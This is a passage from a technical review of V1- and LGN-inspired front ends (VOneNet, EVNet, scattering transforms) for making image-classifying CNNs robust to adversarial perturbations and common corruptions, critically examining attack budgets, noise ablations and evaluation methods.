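Their recordings covered the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images of textures and noise patterns. For each of 30 networks trained on ImageNet, Dapello and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts every neuron's response from the activity of the network's units. A network's V1 match is the share of the variation in the neurons' responses that this regression explains on images left out of the fit. They then attacked each network with PGD in three norms, at budgets of 1/1020 in ℓ∞, 0.15 in ℓ2 and 40 in ℓ1, and averaged its accuracy under the three attacks.

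The correlation between V1 match and accuracy under attack was 0.85. Three of the networks had been adversarially trained, and they matched V1 better than all the others, although their training used no neural data. Without those three, the correlation was still 0.73.

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found nearly the same relationship (0.77) with 40 networks and a different set of macaque recordings. As a possible explanation, they report that many units in ordinary networks responded most to the finest striped patterns, which few V1 cells prefer, and that adversarially trained networks had fewer such units. A good V1 match may therefore partly mean that a network relies less on fine detail, in which case a plain low-pass filter might provide some of the same benefit.

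Robustness is also more closely tied to some kinds of brain similarity than to brain similarity in general. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack on 118 networks, at ℓ∞ budgets of up to 1/255, and compared the results with the networks' scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to brains or human behaviour. The average match with neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. One of the strongest individual predictors was the match with V1 responses to textures, which comes from the same recordings that Dapello and colleagues used. The link may not exist for later visual areas, such as V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially robust ImageNet networks with recordings from these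 two areas and found no closer match than for ordinary networks.

VOneNet directly tests whether making a network more like V1 makes it robust, which a correlation across finished networks can't establish. Its V1 properties are built in by hand instead of learned by training on recordings.

### How the front end works

Dapello and colleagues replace the first block of layers in a standard network with a model of V1, the VOneBlock. Their main version modifies ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer CNN. The VOneBlock has three stages, and none of its weights change during training.

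The first stage is a bank of Gabor filters of the form

G(x, y) = (1 / 2πσₓσᵧ) · exp(−x′²/2σₓ² − y′²/2σᵧ²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

The coordinates x′ and y′ are x and y rotated by the filter's orientation θ, f is the spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are), φ is their phase, and σₓ and σᵧ set the size of the Gaussian envelope. An ordinary CNN learns its first filters from data, whereas VOneNet draws their parameters at random from the distributions of orientation, frequency and receptive-field size that physiologists measured in macaque V1 in the 1980s and around 2000. There is no such data for the phase, so it comes from a uniform distribution. To convert the measurements to pixels, Dapello and colleagues assume that an image fills 8 degrees of the visual field. The resulting filters vary in size and frequency by more than a factor of ten, much more than a CNN's learned filters, and need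 patches of 25 × 25 pixels, compared with 7 × 7 in ResNet50.

The second stage turns the filter outputs into cell responses. If s(φ) is the output of a filter with phase φ, then

simple cell: z = max(0, s(φ))

complex cell: z = √( [s(φ)² + s(φ + 90°)²] / 2 )

The two filters in a complex cell have stripes a quarter-cycle apart, so if an edge moves slightly, one filter's output falls as the other's rises and the cell's response stays about the same. The standard VOneBlock has 256 simple-cell and 256 complex-cell channels at each of 56 × 56 positions, or about 1.6 million units.

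The third stage adds neural noise whose variance follows the mean, as in V1. The model first rescales each response z to the size of a real spike count, r = az + b, then adds Gaussian noise with variance r, and finally undoes the rescaling. With ξ as a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, the result is

z̃ = z + (√(az + b) / a) · ξ

The constants a and b come from spike counts in a 25-millisecond window. The recorded neurons averaged 0.324 spikes in that window when the animal saw an image and 0.073 when it did not. A variance of 0.324 means a standard deviation of 0.57, so for a typical unit the noise is larger than the response. The network can still recognise objects because later layers pool over many units.

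The noise stays on during both training and testing. Real spike counts are whole numbers, and drawing them from a Poisson distribution would have shattered the gradients. Dapello and colleagues chose the Gaussian approximation partly to avoid this. Because ξ does not depend on the image, an attacker can differentiate through the formula.

After the VOneBlock, a small trainable layer reduces the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network takes as input. This layer and the rest of the network are then trained on ImageNet in the usual way. The model has no separate stage for the retina or the LGN, but Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) later added one.

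### Results on ImageNet

Dapello and colleagues attacked the networks with 64-step PGD, averaging ten gradients per step for the noisy ones. They used two budgets in each norm: 1/1020 and 1/255 in ℓ∞, 0.15 and 0.6 in ℓ2, and 40 and 160 in ℓ1. The table shows the average accuracy over all six settings, along with accuracy on clean images and on common corruptions. One comparison network was adversarially trained at 4/255. Another was trained on noise designed to confuse it and on images restyled as paintings, a combination that was then the best defence against corruptions.

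| Network (all ResNet50) | Clean | PGD, six settings | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Confusing noise and repainted images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| VOneBlock in front | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

On these figures, VOneNet is nearly as accurate under attack as an adversarially trained network and nine percentage points more accurate on clean images, and it trains without adversarial examples. The same front end also helped two other networks, AlexNet and CORnet-S.

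The budgets are very small, though. In ℓ∞ they are 1/1020 and 1/255, a sixteenth and a quarter of the usual 4/255. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of one brightness level, too small for an ordinary image file to store. At 1/255, VOneNet's accuracy was 30%, and a more carefully tuned attack on 500 images reduced it to 26%, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary ResNet50. At 4/255, VOneNet was close to chance. The front end lets the network withstand perturbations roughly four times as large as before, which is not enough to reach the standard budget.

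The small budgets also make the comparison with adversarial training less favourable to VOneNet than it looks. Training the comparison network to withstand perturbations of 4/255 lowered its clean accuracy by 13 points, but the test used only smaller perturbations. A network adversarially trained at 1/255 or less would be a fairer comparison and would probably lose less clean accuracy. Such networks exist (Kong and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained at 0.5/255), but Dapello and colleagues did not include one.

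The gain looks real within its range. When Dapello and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps to 1,000 and the number of averaged gradients to 128, and tried several random restarts, accuracy fell only slightly further. They also switched the noise off and ran the Brendel–Bethge attack, which exposed DIM's weakness. It gave nearly the same result as PGD.

### Which parts of the front end matter

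To find the source of the gain, Dapello and colleagues altered one part of the VOneBlock at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change from the complete VOneNet, in percentage points.

| Change to the VOneBlock | PGD | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Simple cells only | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
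| Complex cells only | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gabor parameters drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Most of the gain in accuracy under PGD attack comes from the noise. Without it, accuracy is about 20.5%, only four points above an ordinary ResNet50. Yet the VOneBlock explains V1 responses about equally well with and without noise. Two front ends can therefore match V1 about equally well but differ by 30 points in accuracy under attack, which casts some doubt on the idea that matching V1 itself produces robustness. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is "far from resolved".

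If VOneNet were robust mainly because it ignores fine detail (the low-pass explanation), removing its high-frequency filters should improve accuracy under attack, but that accuracy fell. Clean accuracy fell by about as much, so the test isn't decisive.

Noise alone doesn't explain all of VOneNet's gain either. Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, scaled to the same spike counts. This network's average gain across attacks and corruptions was less than half of VOneNet's. The filters and the noise therefore help more together than the sum of their separate effects. But ResNet50's learned filters are a weak control for Gabor filters, because the network can adapt them during training to make the signal larger relative to the noise, which it can't do with VOneBlock's fixed filters.

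When Dapello and colleagues trained with noise but turned it off for the attack and the test, more than half of the gain in robustness remained, so training with noise must have changed what the later layers learned, not merely confused the attacker. V1's large number of cells seems not to help, since VOneBlocks with 64 or 128 channels were more robust to attack than the standard one with 512.

### How noise hides a perturbation

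In a follow-up paper, *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) examined how the noise affects the network's representations. In a noisy layer, the same image produces a different pattern of activity with each draw of the noise, and together these patterns form a cloud. A perturbation moves the cloud, but if the shift is small, the clean and attacked clouds still overlap.

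A single unit is enough to see why this protects the network. Suppose that the noise has a constant standard deviation σ and that a perturbation shifts the unit's mean response by δ. Someone who sees one response and has to guess whether the image was clean or attacked will be wrong, at best, with probability

Φ(−δ / 2σ)

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. With δ = 0.1σ the guess is wrong 48% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. The later layers see nothing but the noisy response, so they are in the same position. Whatever they compute, the shift cannot change the probability of any particular answer by more than about four percentage points. With δ = 4σ, the guess is wrong only 2% of the time, and the protection is gone.

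For many independent units, the ratio δ/σ becomes √Σᵢ(δᵢ/σᵢ)². Small shifts add up over a large layer, and a perturbation four times as large makes this combined ratio about four times as large. This would explain why VOneNet does well at 1/1020 and fails at 4/255. Randomized smoothing relies on a similar argument, but it adds the noise to the pixels instead of after the first filters.

Dapello and colleagues measured the overlap by training a linear classifier to tell the two clouds apart. They drew 5,000 samples for each of 10 ImageNet images and 1,000 for each of 20 CIFAR-10 images. The classifier did poorly at small budgets, which means the clouds overlapped. It improved as the budget grew and the network's accuracy fell.

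The same noise also blurs the differences between classes. If δ is the distance between a typical cat and a typical dog, the formula gives the rate at which the network confuses them, and this rate rises with σ. On CIFAR-10, Dapello and colleagues trained a small VOneNet at a range of noise levels. Clean accuracy fell as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack rose to a peak and then fell too, because attacked images are no easier to recognise than clean ones. With noise that scaled with each unit's activity, as in V1, accuracy under attack levelled off at high noise instead of falling.

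VOneNet and adversarially trained networks both match V1 well, but they get their robustness in different ways. When Dapello and colleagues followed the cloud of perturbed versions of one image through an adversarially trained ResNet50, the cloud's width stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. In VOneNet the cloud grew, as it did in the ordinary network. A V1-like first stage also doesn't make everything after it more brain-like. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measured how much a network straightens the path that a changing image traces through its layers, as human vision is thought to do. The paths grew straighter with depth in the biologically inspired models it tested, except in a VOneNet, where they were more curved in the later layers.

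Two more experiments in the 2021 paper suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on V1's kind of noise. In one, Dapello and colleagues replaced the V1-like noise with Gaussian noise, equally strong in every unit and scaled to the front end's average activity. The network was only marginally less robust. In the other, they added Gaussian noise to a speech-recognition network, after a stage that imitates the ear's frequency filters. At the best noise level, this network was only slightly less robust than an adversarially trained version. The benefit seems to come from noise of about the same size as the signal, and matching the variance of each unit's noise to its mean response seems to add little.

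### The retest on CIFAR-10

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the V1 front end on CIFAR-10 at a standard ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 8/255. They replaced the first of three convolutional layers in a small CNN with the front end and compared the resulting network with an adversarially trained CNN of the same type.

Su and Kempe also tried a front end from mathematics, the wavelet scattering transform. It passes the image through fixed wavelets (small wave patterns at several scales and orientations), takes the magnitude of each output, and averages it over a neighbourhood. It also filters the magnitudes again to recover some of the detail that averaging removes. Its filters are not tuned to neural data. They added plain Gaussian noise to the transform's output and adjusted only the noise level.

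Their PGD attack took 20 steps and averaged ten gradients at each. They also ran the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models.

| Front end | Noise | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | V1-like | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters | V1-like | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Scattering | Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
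| Scattering | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering | None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| None (adversarial training) | None | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The V1 model's accuracy under AutoAttack is 27.6%, slightly higher than the adversarially trained network's 26.2%, but PGD found adversarial examples against the V1 model for over 90% of the images. Those examples exist whether or not AutoAttack finds them. Robust accuracy can be no higher than accuracy under the strongest attack, so the V1 model's is at most 9.5%. The adversarially trained network's is at most 26.2%, since AutoAttack was the stronger attack there, and the best scattering result is at most 24.8%.

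AutoAttack did worse than PGD on every noisy model in the table and at least as well on every model without noise. This is probably because AutoAttack keeps the most successful perturbation it finds. On a noisy model, that perturbation may have succeeded only because of one lucky draw of the noise, and it fails when the model classifies the image again with fresh noise.

Front ends can defeat standard attacks even without noise. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with a fully differentiable front end that lost only a few points of accuracy under 50-step PGD with five restarts. A variant of BPDA, an attack that replaces the front end's gradient with a simpler one, fooled them almost every time. Hoak and colleagues dropped all seven VOneNets from their survey because AutoAttack would not run on them, and took this as a sign that earlier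 work might have overestimated their robustness. The failed runs are weak evidence of that, since standard AutoAttack assumes a deterministic model, and the 9.5% under PGD is much better evidence.

Even 9.5% may overstate the model's robustness. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a program that gave the same answer for every image would score 10% under any attack. The V1 model retains some robustness that the ordinary CNN lacks, but at this budget it is of no practical use.

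At σ = 0.1, the scattering model's clean accuracy was within about two points of the V1 model's, and its accuracy under PGD was more than twice as high. The noise is essential to this result too. The paper's title overstates the contrast between wavelets and monkeys, because scattering wavelets are oriented, band-pass filters much like Gabor filters, and taking their magnitude is close to what a complex cell does. The scattering transform drops the measured V1 parameters and the simple cells, and adds a second round of filtering and a lot of local averaging. It represents each image with 15,552 numbers, while the V1 front end uses more than half a million. The averaging could account for much of the advantage, because it cancels perturbations that change quickly from pixel to pixel, but Su and Kempe did not test it separately. They also did not report whether more steps or more gradients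 per step would lower the 24.8% further.

Their model with random filters is close to a generic control for a V1 front end, because it uses the same noise formula but no Gabor filters. It scored 0.1% under PGD, so the Gabor filters seem to contribute to robustness. But the random filters also gave higher clean accuracy, which suggests another possible explanation: their outputs may have been larger, so the same noise had less effect.

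Noise strength also complicates another of Su and Kempe's results. When they replaced the V1-like noise in the V1 front end with plain Gaussian noise, accuracy under PGD dropped to about zero. They concluded that both the rescaling to spike counts and the link between variance and activity are essential. But the Gaussian noise was much weaker. With their settings of a = 0.35 and b = 0.07, the V1-like noise has a standard deviation of 0.76 for a silent unit and 1.85 for a unit with a response of 1, while the strongest Gaussian noise they tried in this front end had a standard deviation of 0.35. When Dapello and colleagues used noise scaled to the size of the signal in 2021, plain Gaussian noise worked almost as well.

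The retest is also not conclusive about the V1 model. The back end was small and weak, and images of 32 × 32 pixels have little room for filters that physiologists measured in degrees of the visual field. In 2021, Dapello and colleagues had to halve the size of the filters for CIFAR-10, which they conceded disrupts the fit to V1. But the main finding doesn't depend on these details, because VOneNet was also close to chance at the standard budget on ImageNet, with large images and the original filters.

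### Do the measured V1 parameters matter?

Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, argue that sampling the filters from primate data matters, although it might seem unnecessary if noise provides most of the robustness. They built two VOneNets that differ only in their Gabor parameters. One draws them from the distributions measured in macaques, including the correlation between a cell's preferred frequency and the size of its receptive field. The other draws each parameter uniformly and independently from the same range. Both use ResNet18, a smaller network than ResNet50, and are trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images.

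The "robustness" in the title refers to common corruptions. Barbulescu and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, and they removed the noise stage from both networks. Averaged over 15 types of corruption, accuracy was 23.9% with the biological parameters, 21.8% with the uniform ones and 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet18. The biological version beat the uniform one on all 15 types, while the uniform version did no better on average than the ResNet18, which has no V1-like front end. The advantage of the biological parameters over the uniform ones was consistent across four training runs but small, about two percentage points.

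Dapello and colleagues had made the same change in 2020, drawing the parameters uniformly in a VOneNet with noise. Accuracy on corrupted images fell by about one point, in line with the later result, while accuracy under attack did not measurably change. There is therefore evidence that V1's exact statistics matter for blur, snow and compression artefacts, but none that they matter for adversarial examples.

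Even for corruptions, the reason may be less specific than the title suggests. Uniform sampling produces many filters that hardly exist in macaques, with very fine stripes and very small receptive fields, and these filters respond most strongly. Barbulescu and colleagues reject the idea that the biological version is simply a low-pass filter, because both versions contain similar numbers of high-frequency filters. But when they multiply the number of filters of each kind by their average response and by the weight the next layer gives them, the very finest stripes have less influence in the biological version and somewhat coarser ones have more. They did not test a front end with the same balance of frequencies but otherwise arbitrary filters, which would separate the two explanations.

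## EVNet: adding a model of the retina and thalamus

VOneNet has no stages for the retina and the LGN. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) adds a fixed model of both, called the SubcorticalBlock. The resulting Early Vision Network (EVNet) consists of the SubcorticalBlock, followed by a VOneBlock and a trainable CNN. The SubcorticalBlock imitates measured LGN responses, unlike DIM's "thalamus", which was a trained denoiser, so EVNet is the most direct test so far of whether LGN-like preprocessing protects a network.

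A year earlier, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) tested a simpler version in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. They placed a noise-free model of the retina and LGN in front of a CNN and called the result RetinaNet (unrelated to the object detector of that name). On Tiny ImageNet, with ResNet18 as the CNN, average accuracy on common corruptions was 22.0% for the plain network, 24.3% with a V1 block, 24.7% with the retina and LGN block, and 26.0% with both. They ran no adversarial attacks, so these results don't measure robustness to adversarial examples.

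### The four stages of the SubcorticalBlock

Most LGN relay cells are parvocellular (P) or magnocellular (M). P cells have small receptive fields and compare colours, for example red in the centre with green in the surround. M cells have larger fields, are insensitive to colour and respond well to low contrast. The SubcorticalBlock has three P channels (red–green, green–red and blue–yellow) and one M channel. Each channel carries positive and negative values, so it represents a pair of ON and OFF cells. The P and M pathways run in parallel and have the same four stages.

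Light adaptation comes first. It compares each pixel value p with the average p̄ of the image:

p′ = p^γ / (p^γ + p̄^γ) − 1/2

The exponent γ sets how steep the response is. A pixel of average brightness has an output of zero, and halving the brightness of the whole picture leaves every output unchanged, because p and p̄ fall together. But the formula makes dark pictures more sensitive to small changes. For a pixel of average brightness the slope is γ/(4p̄), so the same small change to that pixel has five times the effect when the picture's average is 0.1 as when it is 0.5.

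The second stage applies the centre-surround filter, a difference of two Gaussians:

w(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²)/r_c²) − k · exp(−(u² + v²)/r_s²)

u and v are distances from the middle of the receptive field, r_c and r_s are the radii of the centre and the surround, and k is the relative strength of the surround. For P cells, r_c is 0.047 degrees. EVNet treats a 224-pixel image as 7 degrees wide, so r_c is 1.5 pixels. The centre on its own is therefore a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about one pixel.

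Contrast normalisation then divides each filter output d by the contrast around it:

response = d / (c₅₀ + √(d² ∗ w_CN))ⁿ

The term under the root is a local average of the squared outputs, weighted by a Gaussian window w_CN, so the root measures local contrast. The formula is a variant of the one for gain control in the retina, with c₅₀ replacing σ and an exponent n that sets the strength of the effect.

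For M cells the fitted values are c₅₀ = 0.19 and n = 0.81. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the filter output is 0.10. On a plain patch with a local contrast of 0.05, the denominator is 0.24 to the power 0.81, or about 0.31, and the response is 0.32. On a busy patch with a local contrast of 0.60, the denominator is about 0.83 and the response is 0.12. An attacker who shifts the filter output by 0.01 would move the response by about 0.03 on the plain patch and 0.01 on the busy one. The effect is much milder for P cells, which have c₅₀ = 1 and n = 1 and would give responses of 0.095 and 0.063.

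The last stage adds Gaussian noise. LGN cells are less variable than V1 cells, and their variance grows more slowly than their mean response. Piper and colleagues scale the responses to the spike counts that physiologists measured in a 50-millisecond window, then add noise in both the SubcorticalBlock and the VOneBlock. They set the VOneBlock noise so that the total variance from both blocks equals the mean response, as in V1.

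The SubcorticalBlock has no feedback from the cortex and does not change over time, so EVNet tests the LGN's filtering and gain control but not its gating.

### Fitting the block to LGN recordings

Piper and colleagues chose the parameters to match published averages for six properties of LGN cells. Four are sizes: the radii of the centre, the surround, and the regions that excite and inhibit the cell. The fifth is how much the response drops when a pattern grows beyond the cell's preferred size, and the sixth is how strongly the response levels off as contrast rises. They showed the model drifting striped patterns like those in the original experiments, measured each property, and minimised

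Σᵢ [log₂(Rᵢ / r̄ᵢ)]²

where Rᵢ is the model's value for property i and r̄ᵢ is the average for real cells. The logarithm makes a value twice too large as costly as one half the right size. An automatic search tried 640 parameter settings for each pathway.

This procedure used no class labels or adversarial attacks, so any robustness the block provides can't come from tuning it on the benchmark.

The fit is uneven, though. The centre and surround radii come within about 4% of the measurements, but the excitatory region of the model's P cells has a radius of 0.094 degrees, compared with 0.236 in the recordings. Their responses also level off with contrast about twice as strongly as those of real P cells. Four of the P pathway's parameters, including c₅₀ and n, ended at or next to the edge of the search range, so a better fit may lie outside it. Light adaptation was local at first, as in the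 usual picture of the retina, but the search kept widening its window until it covered nearly the whole image, and Piper and colleagues replaced it with the global average described above. They also note that four channels built from average cells leave out the variety of real LGN cells.

### Accuracy at each budget

Piper and colleagues followed the 64-step PGD protocol that Dapello and colleagues used for VOneNet, but extended the range of attack budgets upwards to include the standard ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They ran the attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, with four budgets in each of three norms, and trained each of their main networks three times.

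For comparison they took an adversarially trained ResNet50 from a public code library, but they give only its average over the twelve attacks. The library's documentation, *Robustness (Python Library)* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), lists accuracies for a ResNet50 trained at 4/255 with the same clean accuracy of 62.4%. The 4/255 and 16/255 figures in the last row of the table come from that documentation.

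| Network (all ResNet50) | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/1020 | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 | Mean of 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.4% | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 8.3% |
| V1 block | 72.9% | 62.6% | 30.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| EVNet (both blocks) | 70.4% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | – | – | 33.4% | 1.4% | 31.3% |

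Adding the retina and LGN raises the average by 2.2 points over the V1 block alone but lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Almost four fifths of the total improvement comes from the second-smallest budget in each norm, where EVNet gains 8.4 points in ℓ∞, 5.7 in ℓ2 and 7.2 in ℓ1. At the smallest budgets the two front ends are about equal, with EVNet slightly worse in ℓ2 and ℓ1, and at the largest budgets both score zero.

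At a perturbation size of 4/255, EVNet's accuracy is 3.0%, which is two and a half times the V1 block's but still too low to be useful as a defence. The adversarially trained network classifies eleven times as many images correctly as EVNet does at that size. EVNet's advantage over the V1 block is much more substantial at 1/255 and looks well beyond the variation between training runs.

EVNet's front end also made two other networks more robust. At 1/255, it raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a compact CNN, from 2.0% to 31.1%, and that of CORnet-Z, a small brain-inspired network, from 0.7% to 19.0%. Clean accuracy fell by 6.7 and 8.5 points respectively, more than with ResNet50. Piper and colleagues did not test these two networks with the V1 block alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the LGN and how much from V1.

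### The average and the composite score

EVNet's mean accuracy of 28.3% is close to the 31.3% of adversarial training, but at the standard budget EVNet is far less accurate. The choice of budgets explains the difference. Half of the test uses perturbations much weaker than those the adversarially trained network learned to withstand, and a quarter uses perturbations so large that the networks with front ends are already close to zero accuracy. On the six smallest budgets, EVNet averages 53.8%, and Dapello and colleagues reported 52.3% for an adversarially trained ResNet50 with the same clean accuracy. If the two measurements are comparable, the adversarially trained network must average about 10% on the six larger budgets, where EVNet averages 2.7%.

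Piper and colleagues rank the networks by a Robustness Score, the unweighted average of three numbers: mean accuracy under the twelve attacks, accuracy on common corruptions, and accuracy under domain shift (pictures in another style, such as cartoons, drawings and sketches). EVNet scores 36.1 and the adversarially trained network 34.4. The adversarially trained network is more accurate under both attacks and domain shift (39.5% against 38.1%), but EVNet scores higher overall because it is more accurate on corruptions (41.9% against 32.5%).

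Keeping the other two numbers and changing only the adversarial part gives quite different rankings:

| Adversarial part of the score | Ordinary | V1 block | EVNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six smallest budgets | 29.5 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 |
| All twelve attacks | 26.8 | 34.5 | 36.1 | 34.4 |
| ℓ∞ at 4/255 only | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.7 | 35.1 |

Such a composite score is reasonable for someone who mostly expects bad weather, noisy cameras and unusual pictures, and perhaps a very weak attacker. It is a poor guide to adversarial robustness, because nine points of accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs can offset a failure under deliberate attack.

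### Removing one part at a time

The ablations matter more than the ranking because they can separate the effect of LGN-like computation from that of added noise. Piper and colleagues removed one part of EVNet at a time and trained each resulting version twice. They attacked these versions at only the six smallest budgets, so the adversarial figures below are much higher than the twelve-attack means.

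| Version | Adversarial, six attacks | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 block only | 50.5% | 40.4% | 72.9% |
| Complete EVNet | 53.8% | 41.9% | 70.5% |
| No subcortical noise | 48.5% | 41.9% | 72.6% |
| No contrast normalisation | 53.5% | 41.7% | 70.7% |
| No light adaptation | 55.1% | 40.4% | 69.8% |
| No M cells | 54.0% | 42.2% | 70.3% |
| No P cells | 46.7% | 34.9% | 60.7% |
| No V1 block | 51.8% | 42.7% | 71.6% |

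Without its noise, the SubcorticalBlock makes the network two points less robust to attack than it is with the V1 block alone. The block's filters, colour channels, light adaptation and contrast normalisation provide no protection by themselves, so EVNet's whole adversarial gain over VOneNet depends on the noise.

The amount of noise doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. Piper and colleagues readjusted the V1 noise in each version so that the accumulated variance still equalled the mean. The version without subcortical noise is therefore about as noisy at the output of the V1 block, but all its noise enters there. Noise added earlier probably helps more because it is harder to remove. The SubcorticalBlock has four channels at each of 224 × 224 positions, about 200,000 noisy values, and the VOneBlock computes 1.6 million units from them, so one fluctuation in the LGN stage reaches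 many V1 units together. Later layers can average away noise that is independent across units but not this shared noise, which remains to mask the attacker's perturbation.

If that is right, any noise added before the Gabor filters might have the same effect. A VOneNet with a slight blur and plain Gaussian noise on its input, adjusted until its clean accuracy falls to EVNet's 70.4%, would test this. Piper and colleagues tested LGN filters without subcortical noise, but they did not run this control or otherwise test early noise without LGN filters. They also did not try increasing the noise in VOneNet, which could also add some robustness while lowering clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Without these comparisons, the gain is evidence for adding noise at an early stage, but it is unclear whether the LGN filters make that noise more useful.

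Contrast normalisation, the most characteristic piece of gain control in the block, contributes 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. This ablation changed more than normalisation, because training became unstable without it and Piper and colleagues had to make the light adaptation ignore very dark pixels. Removing light adaptation raised accuracy under attack by 1.3 points, and by 3.3 points at 1/255. Light adaptation is more sensitive in dark pictures, which could explain this, but nobody has tested whether the extra errors occur there. It helps a little with corruptions.

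The P cells help EVNet to recognise objects in general, but they don't appear to have any special role against perturbations. Removing them lowers accuracy under attack by seven points, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images by ten points, because the network then receives only one coarse channel without colour. Under attack, EVNet keeps 76% of its clean accuracy with the P cells and 77% without them.

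A network with the SubcorticalBlock and no V1 block reached 51.8% accuracy under attack, slightly more than a network with only the V1 block, and had the highest accuracy of any version on corrupted images. Four noisy channels can therefore do about as well as 512 channels of carefully sampled Gabor filters. Monkeys have a direct connection from the LGN that bypasses V1, but adding one to the model made no difference.

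### A closer match with V1 without more robustness

EVNet is also relevant to the idea that similarity to the brain produces robustness. Piper and colleagues compared the networks with monkey V1 on 22 response properties, such as orientation tuning width and surround suppression. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.637, the V1 block 0.754 and EVNet 0.826. EVNet's score is an impressive result for the neuroscience because nobody had tuned the SubcorticalBlock to V1. The improvement was largest for receptive-field size and surround suppression, but EVNet was slightly worse than the V1 block at predicting the responses of individual V1 neurons.

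Removing either the M cells (0.763) or contrast normalisation (0.768) eliminates nearly all of the improvement in response properties but leaves accuracy under attack unchanged. The version without P cells has the highest V1 score, 0.845, and the lowest accuracy under attack. In this family of networks, the parts that make the model more like V1 are therefore different from those that make it harder to fool.

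The results are similar for shape bias, a measure of how closely a network's vision resembles human vision. The test uses pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among the answers that match either the shape or the texture, it counts the share that match the shape. People mostly go by shape, while ordinary CNNs rely more on texture. Shape bias was 18.8% for ResNet50, 31.6% with the V1 block and 48.9% for EVNet. Without P cells, it rose to 77.8%, but the network was also much worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

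The evidence for LGN-like computation is stronger on common corruptions. Without subcortical noise, EVNet is 1.5 points more accurate on corrupted images than the V1 block alone, and adding the noise doesn't improve that average. The 2024 version, which had no noise at all, showed a similar benefit. The benefit depends on the type of corruption, however. EVNet does better on noise and blur, but its accuracy on the weather corruptions (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) is 30.6%, compared with 36.1% for the ordinary ResNet50. One might have expected EVNet's light and contrast adaptation to help with these.

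### Checks for gradient masking

Every formula in the SubcorticalBlock is differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients through the whole network. Piper and colleagues used 500 images to check whether averaging ten gradients per step was enough, and found that raising the number to 64 lowered accuracy at 1/255 only marginally. They also plotted accuracy against the number of PGD steps at the second-smallest budget in each norm and report that the attack had converged. Larger budgets consistently made the attacks more successful.

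These checks are sensible and cover the budgets where EVNet's advantage is greatest, but they all concern one type of attack. Piper and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, or the Brendel–Bethge attack with the noise switched off, which Dapello and colleagues had used on VOneNet. They also did not test another loss function or transfer adversarial examples from a noise-free copy of the network. AutoAttack alone wouldn't be a sufficient test, since it has been less effective than PGD against noisy V1 models.

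Division by local contrast is a specific reason to test EVNet with more attacks. Changing one pixel alters both a unit's own drive and its neighbours' denominators, so the loss surface may be more curved than VOneNet's. An adaptive attacker could start from several random points, or freeze the normalisation at its clean-image values and unfreeze it later. Such an attack might reduce EVNet's 38.8% accuracy at 1/255 and narrow its lead over VOneNet. It could hardly change the conclusion at 4/255, where ordinary PGD already reduces EVNet's accuracy to 3%.

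### Combining the front end with data augmentation

PRIME is a training method that alters each image with random mixtures of distortions, and is among the strongest defences against common corruptions. Piper and colleagues took networks that had finished ordinary training and trained them with PRIME for another 50 epochs (passes through the training set).

| Network trained with PRIME | Clean | Adversarial, 12 attacks | Corruptions | Domain shift | Robustness Score |
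|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 14.3% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 36.5 |
| V1 block | 74.0% | 28.7% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 42.1 |
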